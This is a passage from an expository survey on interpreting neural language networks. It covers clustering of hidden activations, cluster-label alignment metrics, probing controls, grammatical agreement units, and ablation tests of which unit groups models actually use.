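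Elman named these branches after seeing them, and acknowledged that the network has no access to what the categories mean. The templates place food nouns only after verbs of eating, so for this network "food" means little more than "can follow *eat*". A table of which words follow which would contain the same information, much as English spelling already contained much of NETtalk's vowel pattern. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* supports this reading by reporting that many ways of clustering hidden activations give similar results, which seem to be implicit in the statistics of the training sequences. The label "noun" therefore fairly summarizes where a word occurs, but any further meaning comes from whoever interprets the clusters.

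Averaging can also produce word classes without any learning, because the hidden activations depend partly on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow similar words. Elman credits this warning to Tony Plate. For example, an untrained network might add a random pattern for the current word to a second random pattern for the previous word, where all the patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If the text alternates between two nouns and two verbs, with every combination equally common, the averages for the two nouns are 1.41 apart, while each noun is 1.73 from each verb, so clustering would separate nouns from verbs.

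Elman therefore clustered every individual occurrence, more than 27,000 in all, and found that no occurrence of one word was on another word's branch. This check is weaker than it seems, because the invented network also passes it if we double the length of the current word's pattern. Every occurrence is then closest to other occurrences of the same word, but the averages still separate the classes, with the two nouns 2.83 apart and each noun 3.00 from each verb. Clustering the activations of Elman's network before training would be a more direct test.

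Another of Elman's experiments shows how much context contributes. Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the trained network without further learning. "Zog" took the same place in the tree as "man" had. The input unit for "zog" had never been active during training, so its weights had never been adjusted, and the resemblance to "man" must have come from the preceding words.

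### Subjects and speech sounds

Some categories depend on a word's role in the sentence. "Window" is a noun in both "The boy broke the window" and "The window broke", but it is the subject only in the second. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) studied such roles with a network of 70 hidden units. The training sentences contained relative clauses, so the network sometimes had to retain whether a subject was singular or plural across several words. After "boys who Mary chases", it correctly predicted a plural verb.

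Elman used principal component analysis to compare the network's activations for pairs of sentences that differed in whether the first noun was singular or plural. Along the second component, the activations for the two sentences differed until the main verb and then converged. The network therefore represented the subject's number along a direction that combines many units, for as long as the task required it. A cluster tree would have made this hard to see, because it shows which states are similar but not how the network moves from one to the next.

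In speech networks, some categories did match single units. Elman and Zipser, in *Learning the hidden structure of speech*, used 505 recordings of nine syllables, such as "ba", "di" and "gu". In one experiment they cut each syllable into a consonant part and a vowel part, which gave 18 types of sound. They then trained a network with six hidden units to produce a randomly assigned code for each type. One hidden unit was on for all nine consonant types and off for all nine vowel types. Another was on only for the three versions of "d", even though their acoustic patterns vary greatly with the following vowel. Because the codes were random, these groupings must have come mainly from the sounds.

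Elman and Zipser also trained networks to reproduce the sounds without any labels. Some hidden units followed vowels or consonants, but others responded to something the researchers could not describe. When they repeated the training from new random weights, they found different units each time, but of the same general kinds. In the networks trained with labels, some response patterns appeared often and others never did. For example, no unit responded to the vowel "u" alone. The comparison was informal, with no matching procedure and no count of runs, but the researchers did at least look for the labelled units again after retraining.

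The number of hidden units also affects the match. Elman and Zipser found that the units followed the sound types more closely in networks with fewer hidden units. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained networks like Elman's on sequences generated by a small artificial grammar. With the minimum number of hidden units, the activation patterns corresponded to the states of the grammar. But networks could recognise the grammar's sequences perfectly without this correspondence, so good performance is not evidence that a network uses the categories in our description of the task.

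### How to score a cluster against a category

Two fractions describe how well a cluster matches a category. Purity is the share of the cluster's members that belong to the category, and coverage is the share of the category's members that the cluster contains. Suppose a text contains 1,200 plural nouns, and a clustering algorithm produces the clusters below, among others.

| Cluster | Tokens | Plural nouns | Purity | Coverage |
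|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 180 | 90% | 15% |
| B | 1,500 | 1,140 | 76% | 95% |
| C | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0.4% |

(The rows come from separate clusterings, since a token can belong to only one cluster at a time.)

Researchers often say that a cluster aligns with a category if its purity is at least 90 per cent. By this rule, A and C align with "plural noun" but B does not, although B contains nearly all the plural nouns. Calling A "the plural cluster" would be misleading, because 85 per cent of plural nouns are outside it. Cluster A might contain only plural names of animals, in which case "animal" would be a better label.

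Purity also depends on the number of clusters and the choice of categories. A cluster with one member is always pure, so increasing the number of clusters tends to raise purity. Using broader categories also tends to raise it, since a cluster that mixes singular and plural nouns is not pure for "plural noun" but is pure for "noun". Clusters are also more likely to match frequent categories by chance.

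Adjusted mutual information avoids some of these problems by comparing two complete groupings. It measures how much knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its category, subtracts the amount expected by chance and rescales the result. The score is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

### A thousand clusters in each layer of BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied the 90 per cent rule to BERT, an early transformer language model. They ran news sentences through the model, recorded the activations for about 210,000 words in context, and divided each layer's activations into 1,000 clusters with Ward's method. They then counted how many clusters in the last layer aligned with existing labels.

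| Type of label | Aligned clusters out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tag, such as person or place | 96 |
| Detailed grammatical category (CCG) | 87 |
| Phrase type and position | 63 |
| Meaning class in the WordNet dictionary | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |
| Shared sequence of letters | 20 |
| Psychological word list (LIWC) | 15 |
| Suffix | 5 |

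A cluster, such as a group of capitalised names, can align with several labels, so the rows can't be added up. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the share of clusters that aligned rose from about 30 to 50 per cent. They had also removed function words such as "the" and "of", which probably made grammatical clusters harder to find.

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, calculated the share that matched at least one label. For the same version of BERT, it was 47.2 per cent on average across layers, so slightly more than half of the clusters matched none. (Their printed formula divides by the size of the category, which would measure coverage. This is probably a slip, because a cluster could hardly ever contain 90 per cent of all nouns.)

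A cluster can be meaningful even if it matches no existing label. Dalvi and colleagues showed three annotators 279 clusters, chosen at random from the 1,000 in the last layer, together with the sentences the words came from. The annotators could invent new labels, and the final judgement was that 243 of the clusters, or 87 per cent, were meaningful. Of the 174 labels they used, 152 were about meaning and only one was about syntax. For example, one cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and a neighbouring one contained decimal numbers used for sums of money. A standard part-of-speech tagger would label both as numbers.

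If 53 per cent of clusters match no existing label and only 13 per cent seem meaningless to annotators, then at least 40 per cent are meaningful but unmatched. This is a rough estimate, because the first figure is an average over layers and the second comes from the last layer. It may also be too high, because people who are given a list of words and allowed to invent a label can often find something in common. The reported agreement of 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compares each annotator with the final consolidated answer, so agreement between the annotators themselves may have been lower. Including some random groups of words would have shown how often annotators find meaning in a group that has none.

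High alignment can also result from clusters that group words by spelling. Among the seven models that Sajjad and colleagues tested, the multilingual model XLM-R had the highest share of matched clusters, at 72.4 per cent. Clusters in the multilingual models often grouped words by shared sequences of letters, which the researchers attributed to how these models split words into small pieces. XLNet had the lowest share, at 43.6 per cent, although it outperforms BERT on a standard set of language tasks.

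Neither study shows that the clusters recur after retraining. Dalvi and colleagues found similar trends in RoBERTa and XLNet, with clusters based on spelling more common in early layers and clusters based on grammar more common in later ones. But as with the n-cut, models can have similar totals without having the same clusters.

### Newer clusterings and a baseline from word counts

Recent studies have extended this approach to more data and other kinds of text. Ward's method needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 words. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a fixed list of cluster centres on a model's activations, with computing requirements close to those of k-means. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) uses k-means on models trained on computer code and compares the clusters with the syntactic labels of programming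 languages, again with an overlap threshold.

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses a language model to classify each cluster as semantic, syntactic, mixed or unclear. The classifier receives the cluster's most common tokens, the words the studied model predicts next, and up to four example contexts. It does not receive the name of the model or the layer, because these might influence its answer. Without the "unclear" option, the classifier would have to put even a random group of tokens into one of the other classes.

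None of these methods shows by itself what a large network adds to simple statistics about word use, but a comparison in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) bears on this. The researchers clustered the representations of 1,049 words and phrases in more than 40 language models and compared the clusters with 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, into which psychologists had sorted the same items. The average adjusted mutual information between clusters and categories was about 0.45 for the models' input representations, which do not depend on context, and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. One version of BERT reached 0.60.

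Two much older methods, word2vec and GloVe, scored about as well as many of the language models' best layers. These methods give each word a single list of numbers based on the words that occur near it, so it seems that most of the agreement with these human categories can be obtained from word co-occurrence alone. In most models, the representations correlated only weakly (below 0.2) with people's judgments of how typical each item is of its category. For example, the models might group robins and penguins as birds without reflecting that people find robins more typical.

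### What a probe can learn by itself

Researchers often train a second model, called a probe, to predict a category from the activations instead of clustering them. If a probe can distinguish plural from singular nouns, the activations contain enough information to do so. But the probe learns from labelled examples, so it may have used the activations only to identify each word and learned from the labels which words are plural.

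A probe can score well by memorizing words if the same words appear in its training and test examples. For example, it might learn that the activation pattern for "dogs" means plural and the one for "cat" means singular. A large layer makes memorizing easier, which is also why Bullinaria's discriminant analysis could separate random groups of words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure this effect. A control task gives every word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dogs" might always be class 7 and "cat" class 2. Since these labels have no linguistic basis, a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 92 per cent on the control task, its selectivity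 is 5 points, and its high accuracy is weak evidence of how the network organises parts of speech. A simpler probe with scores of 94 and 60 per cent would be more informative.

Clustering avoids this problem because it doesn't use the labels to form the groups. But it misses categories that are present in a few directions and contribute little to overall distance. A poor match between clusters and parts of speech therefore doesn't mean that information about parts of speech is absent.

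Probes can also rank individual units by how useful they are for predicting a category. Dalvi and colleagues used this method to find the smallest set of BERT units that could identify a category. They needed 74 units for names of people and 19 for their fine-grained cluster of Muslim names. They concluded that the finer category allows the selection of more specialised units.

Antverg and Belinkov (2022) identified two pitfalls in such rankings. The first is that researchers usually test a ranking with the same probe that produced it, which confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. For example, a strong probe can get good results even from poorly chosen units. The second, which also affects Watanabe's correlations, is that a ranking shows which units contain information, but the model may not use the information in those units. A unit that represents plurals perfectly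 would rank first even if switching it off had no effect on the model's output.

The figures of 19 and 74 have the same limitation, because they describe how many units a probe needs rather than how many BERT uses. If several units are near-copies, a small probe may keep one and drop the rest, and a second probe trained on the same activations could keep a different one. To show that labelled units recur, researchers would have to repeat the ranking with new probes before comparing it across retrained networks.

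### Units for grammatical agreement

Agreement is a useful test because it has a definite right answer. In "the keys to the cabinet are here", the verb must be plural to agree with "keys", despite the singular noun just before it. Lakretz and colleagues (2019, 2021) switched off selected units in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, and identified units responsible for number agreement. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for such units in seven published language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

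The study used 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in English. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other breaks a rule. For every residual-stream unit, the study compared the size of the activation at the end of the two kinds of sentence, then selected the 1 per cent of units with the greatest difference. In a version of Gemma with 34 layers of 2,560 units, that comes to 870 units.

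This procedure always selects 1 per cent of the units, whether or not they form a real group, so Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked the selection in two ways. They first repeated the procedure on separate halves of the sentences. The two sets of selected units overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent, depending on the phenomenon, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. They then set the selected units to zero and tested each model on new sentence pairs. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for random units. The drop ranged from 20.9 per cent in Gemma to 0.8 per cent in DeepSeek.

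They also measured how many of the selected units different phenomena had in common.

| Comparison | Average share of selected units in common |
|---|---|
| Within determiner–noun agreement ("this dog", "these dogs") | 68.9% |
| Within subject–verb agreement | 40.3% |
| Within anaphor agreement ("she" with "herself") | 23.1% |
| Between different types of agreement | 15.3 to 23.2% |
| Agreement and replaced nouns or verbs | 13.3% |
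| Agreement and other grammatical phenomena | 5.7 to 8.2% |
| Chance | 1% |

Different types of agreement shared more units with one another than with the rest of grammar. Phenomena in other linguistic categories shared far fewer units. Those involving quantifiers, such as "every" and "few", had almost none in common, and no unit was selected for all 67 phenomena. Linguists had grouped the phenomena in advance, so the study could show that a category did not match the network's units. This is harder to show when a researcher names clusters after seeing them.

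The row for replaced nouns and verbs weakens the conclusion somewhat. In this control, the researchers replaced words in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3 per cent, almost as much as some types of agreement overlapped with each other. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to odd or unexpected words in general. The comparison with chance also favours the conclusion, because each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a position that responds to agreement can keep much of its activation across many layers and be counted as a separate unit in each.

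In Gemma, the English and Russian agreement units overlapped by about 10 per cent, and the English and Chinese ones by about 2 per cent. Across 57 languages, the units for subject–verb agreement overlapped more between languages with more similar syntax.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the units stay the same across sentences, but only in one trained copy of each model, not in copies retrained from other seeds. The seven models suggest that the relation between types of agreement may recur, since the greater overlap appears in their average. The units themselves are less likely to recur, because residual-stream units matched only weakly between seeds in the work of de Varda and colleagues, although agreement units could be an exception. A direct test would select the agreement units in several retrained copies, then compare the units' responses and the pattern of overlaps.

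### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

Researchers also use language models to explain the features of sparse autoencoders, then test whether each explanation predicts when its feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to networks that had not been trained on language.

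They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they used the same models before training and copies whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model explain them. They scored each explanation by having a language model use it to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activated the feature.

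In the largest models, trained and random networks had similar scores. Scores fell to about chance only in a different control, where every occurrence of a word received new random input numbers. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, so the similarity seems to depend on model size.

A random network can produce explainable features because it still gives each word a consistent pattern of activation. A dictionary can then learn a feature for the word "bank", and the explanation "active on the word *bank*" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if all the activation is on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, while features in random networks mostly remained tied to one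 or a few tokens.

An accurate explanation is therefore not evidence that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network. They claim that an average explanation score can fail to reveal differences between the dictionaries of trained and randomised networks, not that no such differences exist.

The same control would be useful for the clusters in BERT. Word identity alone probably can't explain most of them, because Dalvi and colleagues allowed each word at most ten occurrences, so a cluster of average size (210 tokens) must contain at least 21 different words. But an untrained BERT might still group words that share a piece such as "-ing", and many of those words are verbs. Subtracting the matches found in an untrained copy would show how many of the 297 part-of-speech clusters depend on learning.

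Comparing features with linguistic categories requires a control for the dictionary as well as for the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained but fixed part of the dictionary at random values. In one version, each feature's decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Across their tests, these restricted dictionaries scored almost as well as ordinary ones on explanations (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on identifying known concepts from a few features (0.69 compared with 0.72). A feature can therefore have a convincing label even if the dictionary's random starting weights largely determine its direction.

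Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic setting, where some features were much more common than others, the dictionaries explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Yet TopK, the best of the four types, recovered only 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common features. If linguistic categories behave similarly, common ones will be overrepresented among the features that researchers find and label.

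### Categories that have no name

Clusters may match linguistic categories poorly because a network's categories need not be the linguist's. Linguists developed their categories to describe languages, while a language model needs whatever distinctions help it predict text. The two clusters of decimal numbers in BERT illustrate this, since different words tend to follow percentages and sums of money. Units that make a model write "an" before a vowel sound would also help it follow a rule of English without corresponding to any part of speech.

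The reply is reasonable, but a researcher can also use it to defend any clustering, by counting clusters that match known labels as successes and treating the rest as evidence that the network has learned something new. Dalvi and colleagues allow that BERT may learn relations between words that people cannot understand. That is possible, but a cluster without an apparent meaning could also result from cutting a continuous range of activations at an arbitrary point.

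Retraining can help separate these cases without anyone having to name the cluster. If networks trained from several seeds form a cluster with largely the same words in the same contexts, and untrained copies do not, the networks probably learn it from the text. That cluster would have better support than a neatly labelled one seen in only one run, but recurrence would not make it a linguistic category. One cluster in BERT combined "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Maid", even in sentences that did not give the person's sex. Such a cluster could recur with every seed because the networks had all learned the same association from the same text.

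## Removing and isolating groups of units to test what the model uses

To find out which groups of units matter, researchers change activations inside a trained network and measure the effect on its output. Clustering alone can't show this, because it measures the distances between activations and not how later weights use them. A cluster that is easy to see, matches a linguistic category and recurs after retraining may still play no part in the output a researcher wants to explain.

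### Strong and weak traces of equally useful properties

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks to compute two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs, each through its own output. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on new inputs. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained about 5 per cent.

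One network's activations formed two clear clusters, one for each value of the easy property, when plotted along their two main directions of variation. The hard property was barely visible in the plot. When the researchers kept only these two directions, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy property but no better than chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard property rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions.

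They also changed the activations directly. For each property, they calculated the difference between the activations expected with and without it, then added or subtracted this difference. Doing this for the easy property could reverse the network's answer about it for every input without changing any answer about the hard one. The clearest clusters in the layer therefore did not affect one of the network's two outputs. The same intervention worked for the hard property with a smaller change.

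An invented layer with two units shows how this can happen. Unit 1 has an activation of 6 when the easy property is present, unit 2 has an activation of 2 when the hard property is present, and both are otherwise at 0. If the properties are independent and equally common, unit 1 accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. Inputs that differ only in the hard property are 2 apart, while those that differ in the easy one are at least 6 apart, so clustering separates them by the easy property. But if the output for the easy property has a weight of 1 from unit 1, and the output for the hard property has a weight of 3 from unit 2, each output receives a signal of 6 when its property is present. Bullinaria's exception words ended up in the wrong clusters for the same reason.

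The bias comes partly from the order of learning. Networks usually learn easy properties first, and when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Networks can also compute hard properties in more ways, which spreads the variance of those properties over different patterns. Common properties were represented more strongly than rare ones of equal difficulty. One type of image classifier was an exception to the bias, representing shape more strongly than colour although it learned colour faster.

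This matters for retraining because comparisons of distances mostly reflect the properties that networks represent most strongly. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard properties looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy ones. Networks may therefore share a computation even when the arrangement of inputs (level three) does not recur. High similarity may also come from simple properties that almost any network represents strongly.

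### Necessity and sufficiency

A group of units is necessary for an output if removing the group changes the output. It is sufficient if the output stays the same when researchers keep the group and remove the other units. "Removing" a unit here means replacing its activation with a value that does not depend on the current input, such as zero or its average activation.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, express both ideas as scores. They study circuits, small sets of parts that together produce a particular behaviour, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. Then

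faithfulness = (m(circuit kept) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(circuit removed) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Here m(all) is measured on the intact model and m(none) on the model with every candidate unit replaced. If m(all) is 5, m(none) is 1, and keeping only the circuit gives 4.6, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If removing the circuit gives 1.4, completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, so it is sufficient for the task, and a completeness of 0, so the units outside it cannot perform the task without it.

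Redundancy complicates both removing and isolating units. Suppose three units each add 2 to an output that turns on when its total exceeds 1. Removing any one or two of them has no effect, so only the group of three is necessary. Each unit is also sufficient by itself, so three researchers studying the same network could each find a sufficient "circuit" that shares no units with the others. Later layers can also make up for damage to earlier ones, which *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) describes as self-repair. A small effect from removing a group is therefore weak evidence that the group normally does nothing.

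The replacement value can also change the result. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, and the model outputs "are" if the activation is above 1. The table shows the result of replacing the activation with zero, with its mean, or with its value on a matching sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number (a counterfactual replacement).

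| Replacement | Plural subject | Singular subject | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, "are" | 0, "is" | 100% |
| Zero | 0, "is" | 0, "is" | 50% |
| Mean | 2, "are" | 2, "are" | 50% |
| Counterfactual | 0, "is" | 4, "are" | 0% |

Zeroing the unit makes it seem necessary only for plurals, while replacing it with the mean makes it seem necessary only for singulars. Replacing it with a counterfactual value does the most damage because this supplies wrong information instead of just removing it.

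Zero can also be an unusual value for a unit. If an activation is always close to 5, it carries little information about the input, but later units may rely on it as they would on a bias. Zeroing it could disrupt the output, while replacing it with its mean would have little effect. In a sufficiency test, zeroing many such units could make a good circuit look inadequate. Means preserve whatever the sentences used to calculate them have in common, so if they replace the activations outside a circuit, the circuit may seem sufficient partly because those units still carry that shared information.

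The size of the group matters as well. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed the 0.5 per cent of units most responsive to each grammatical phenomenon, accuracy fell by 5.34 per cent, compared with 0.97 per cent for random units. When they zeroed 5 per cent of units, accuracy fell by 15.17 per cent for the most responsive units and 12.72 per cent for random ones. Removing that many units does so much general damage that the choice of units hardly matters.

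### Discovering groups from their effects

Most of these tests start with a behaviour the researcher has chosen. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, by Shilov, Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and Imperial College London, instead searches for groups first and then examines what they do. The researchers ran about ten million text prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer language model, and looked for hidden units that repeatedly influenced the same predictions.

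For each prompt, they gave every unit an attribution score, which estimates its influence on the most probable next token:

attribution = |h × ∂ log p/∂h|

Here h is the unit's activation at the end of the prompt, and p is the probability of that token. The derivative measures how much log p changes when h changes slightly. A unit with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 scores 0.6, while one with an activation of 10 and a derivative of 0.01 scores 0.1. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring units in each layer.

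They then built a graph that links units attributed on the same prompts. The strength of a link depends on how far the number of shared prompts exceeds the number expected by chance. Suppose one unit is attributed on 200 of 10,000 prompts and another on 300. If the units were unrelated, they should share about 200 × 300 / 10,000 = 6 prompts. The standard deviation is about √6, or 2.4, so 40 shared prompts give a z-score of (40 − 6)/2.4, or about 14. The researchers kept links with a z-score of at least 8 and at least five shared prompts.

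The researchers divided the graph into groups using Leiden, a successor to the Louvain algorithm. A group's score is the sum, over every pair of units in it, of the strength of their link minus a constant γ, called the resolution. Suppose units P and Q have a link of 100, and each has a link of 50 to unit R. With γ = 32, the group of three scores 68 + 18 + 18 = 104, more than the 68 for P and Q alone. With γ = 64, the three score 36 − 14 − 14 = 8, less than the 36 for P and Q alone, so the algorithm leaves R out. The researchers pooled the groups from six resolutions between 32 and 1,024 and kept those with at most 128 units. They removed 17 "always on" units, which were among the top five in their layer on more than a fifth of prompts.

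The last step tested the groups on about ten million new prompts. The researchers zeroed units and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, where p is a token's probability before the intervention and q is its probability afterwards. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities don't change. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a change to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.04, and a change to 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.79.

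A group explains a prompt if it passes three tests within the same set of layers:

| Test | Units zeroed in those layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | the group | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all except the group and the always-on units | at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | all except the always-on units | at least 0.7 |

The third test is needed because any group would look sufficient in layers that hardly affect the prediction. The researchers listed the layers that contain members of the group and tested every run of consecutive entries in that list. A group that passes accounts only for what the hidden units in the tested layers contribute, since the attention heads and the other layers remain active.

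### How much the groups explain

For 10.3 per cent of the new prompts, at least one group explained the contribution of one or more layers. For 8.7 per cent of prompts, a single group explained at least four layers, and for 3.3 per cent, a single group explained at least twelve. The groups have many functions, such as completing fixed phrases, closing brackets, copying names from earlier in the text and adding numbers. Grammar groups made up only 2.9 per cent of the groups that a language model classified, but they accounted for 15.3 per cent of the prompts that the classified groups explained.

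As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues swapped units at random between groups, keeping the number of units each group had in each layer. In a smaller experiment that used one million prompts to find the groups, the shuffled groups explained about 3 per cent of prompts, compared with 9.9 per cent for the real ones. Shuffled groups may pass the tests because so many groups and runs of layers are tried that some pass by chance, or because one influential unit can be enough for a group of otherwise unrelated units to pass. Passing all three tests on a prompt therefore does not prove that a group's members work together.

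The same experiment supports Lampinen and colleagues' distinction between strength and use. Groups of units selected by activation size alone explained only 2.7 per cent of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. Groups selected by the derivative alone explained 6.3 per cent.

The results also depend on the resolution. The best single setting explained 5.7 per cent of prompts, and pooling six settings nearly doubled this. The researchers acknowledge that the groups are sensitive to the prompts used to build the graph, and that failing to find a group does not show that none exists. Each run of Leiden assigns a unit to only one group, even if the unit takes part in several computations. The method also examines only the last position in the prompt, so it misses units that contribute at earlier words.

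All the experiments, including those in the appendices, use one trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B, so they do not test whether the groups recur in a retrained model. Such a test could compare the prompts that each group explains and the tokens it promotes, without needing to match individual units.

### Six units for the word after "an"

One group makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel sound after "an". It has six units, each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen without regard to whether the group explained them, removing these units changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random units usually changed almost nothing.

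Zeroing all of the 86,016 units in those layers except the six and four always-on units gave a median divergence of only 0.053. The group is therefore necessary and sufficient for most of these prompts. Zeroing the six as well raised the divergence to 3.15, which is less than the 4.99 from removing the six alone. Some of the other units presumably make words that do not fit after "an" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

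The individual members are much less important. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of the six units on 100 prompts that the group explained. They still zeroed the other units in those layers, except for the always-on ones.

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except the layer-14 and layer-5 units | 0.65 |
| All except the layer-14, layer-12 and layer-5 units | 2.20 |
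| Only the layer-14 unit | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 unit is the most effective by itself, but the others can replace it. The researchers call this redundant voting. Removing one unit at a time would therefore make it look as if none of the six mattered. A retrained model might do the same job with a different number of units, which Li and colleagues suspected happens in image classifiers.

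Other groups are less redundant. In a group of seven units that copies names from earlier in a prompt, removing one particular unit raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Redundancy therefore has to be measured for each group, because it cannot be inferred from the group's size.

### Units selected for language and reasoning

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, then selected the residual-stream units whose activations were most reliably higher for the sentences. In all ten models where they switched units off, removing as little as 0.125 per cent of the units by this selection lowered performance on language tests much more than removing random units. After losing 1 per cent of their units this way, most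 of the models shown in the paper could no longer complete "The quick brown fox", but they could after losing the same number of random units.

The random control used three random draws of units from each model, not three retrained copies. Results were less consistent for units involved in demanding reasoning or in understanding other people's beliefs. Removing them had the expected effect in only some models. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model that cannot read its instructions will fail at any task given in words. The damage from removing language units therefore does not show that they are separate from reasoning units.

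Another reason random units are an easy comparison is that many of them may hardly matter for any task. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), removing units associated with verbs changed 46.3 per cent of verb tags, compared with 4.5 per cent for random units. A more demanding comparison is with units that matter for a different task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

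Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The researchers scored each hidden unit by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two prompts by a derivative that measures the unit's influence on the answer. A unit scores highly only if its activation differs between the prompts and the answer depends on it. They selected the top 0.1 per cent of units with positive scores for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model.

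They measured the overlap between two tasks' sets by dividing the number of units in both sets by the number in either. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap gave four clusters that agreed well with the four domains (adjusted Rand index 0.78). But at 12.9 per cent, two sets of 2,000 units have only about 460 in common. Tasks in the same domain therefore share a minority of their most important units, so these "modules" have no sharp boundaries. The difference also shrinks as the sets grow. With the top 5 per cent of units, the overlaps were 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them.

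Next, the researchers took the units selected for one task and replaced their activations while the model performed another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The difference was not statistically significant for social reasoning alone. The researchers repeated the test on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with three kinds of replacement. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for tasks in the same domain and in other domains.

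| Units selected for | Counterfactual: same, other | Mean: same, other | Zero: same, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6, 0.4 | 6.2, 0.6 | 8.5, 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9, 2.7 | 8.0, 0.6 | 6.2, 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9, 3.6 | 1.8, 0.6 | 3.7, 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6, 1.5 | 1.9, 0.6 | 1.5, 0.6 |

The separation between domains remains with every replacement, but performance drops much less when the replacement does not supply the wrong answer. For physical and social reasoning, removing information from these units lowers the score by less than 4 points, so the model must be able to do most of this reasoning with other units.

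Han and colleagues found that removing language units hardly affects reasoning, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues found that it disables the model. The two studies selected different units. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared responses to sentences and nonsense, which selects any unit that distinguishes readable text. Han and colleagues contrasted "key" with "keys" and used a derivative to select units by their effect on one grammatical choice. In image classifiers, upstream measures (how units respond) and downstream measures (what units affect) also produced different groups.

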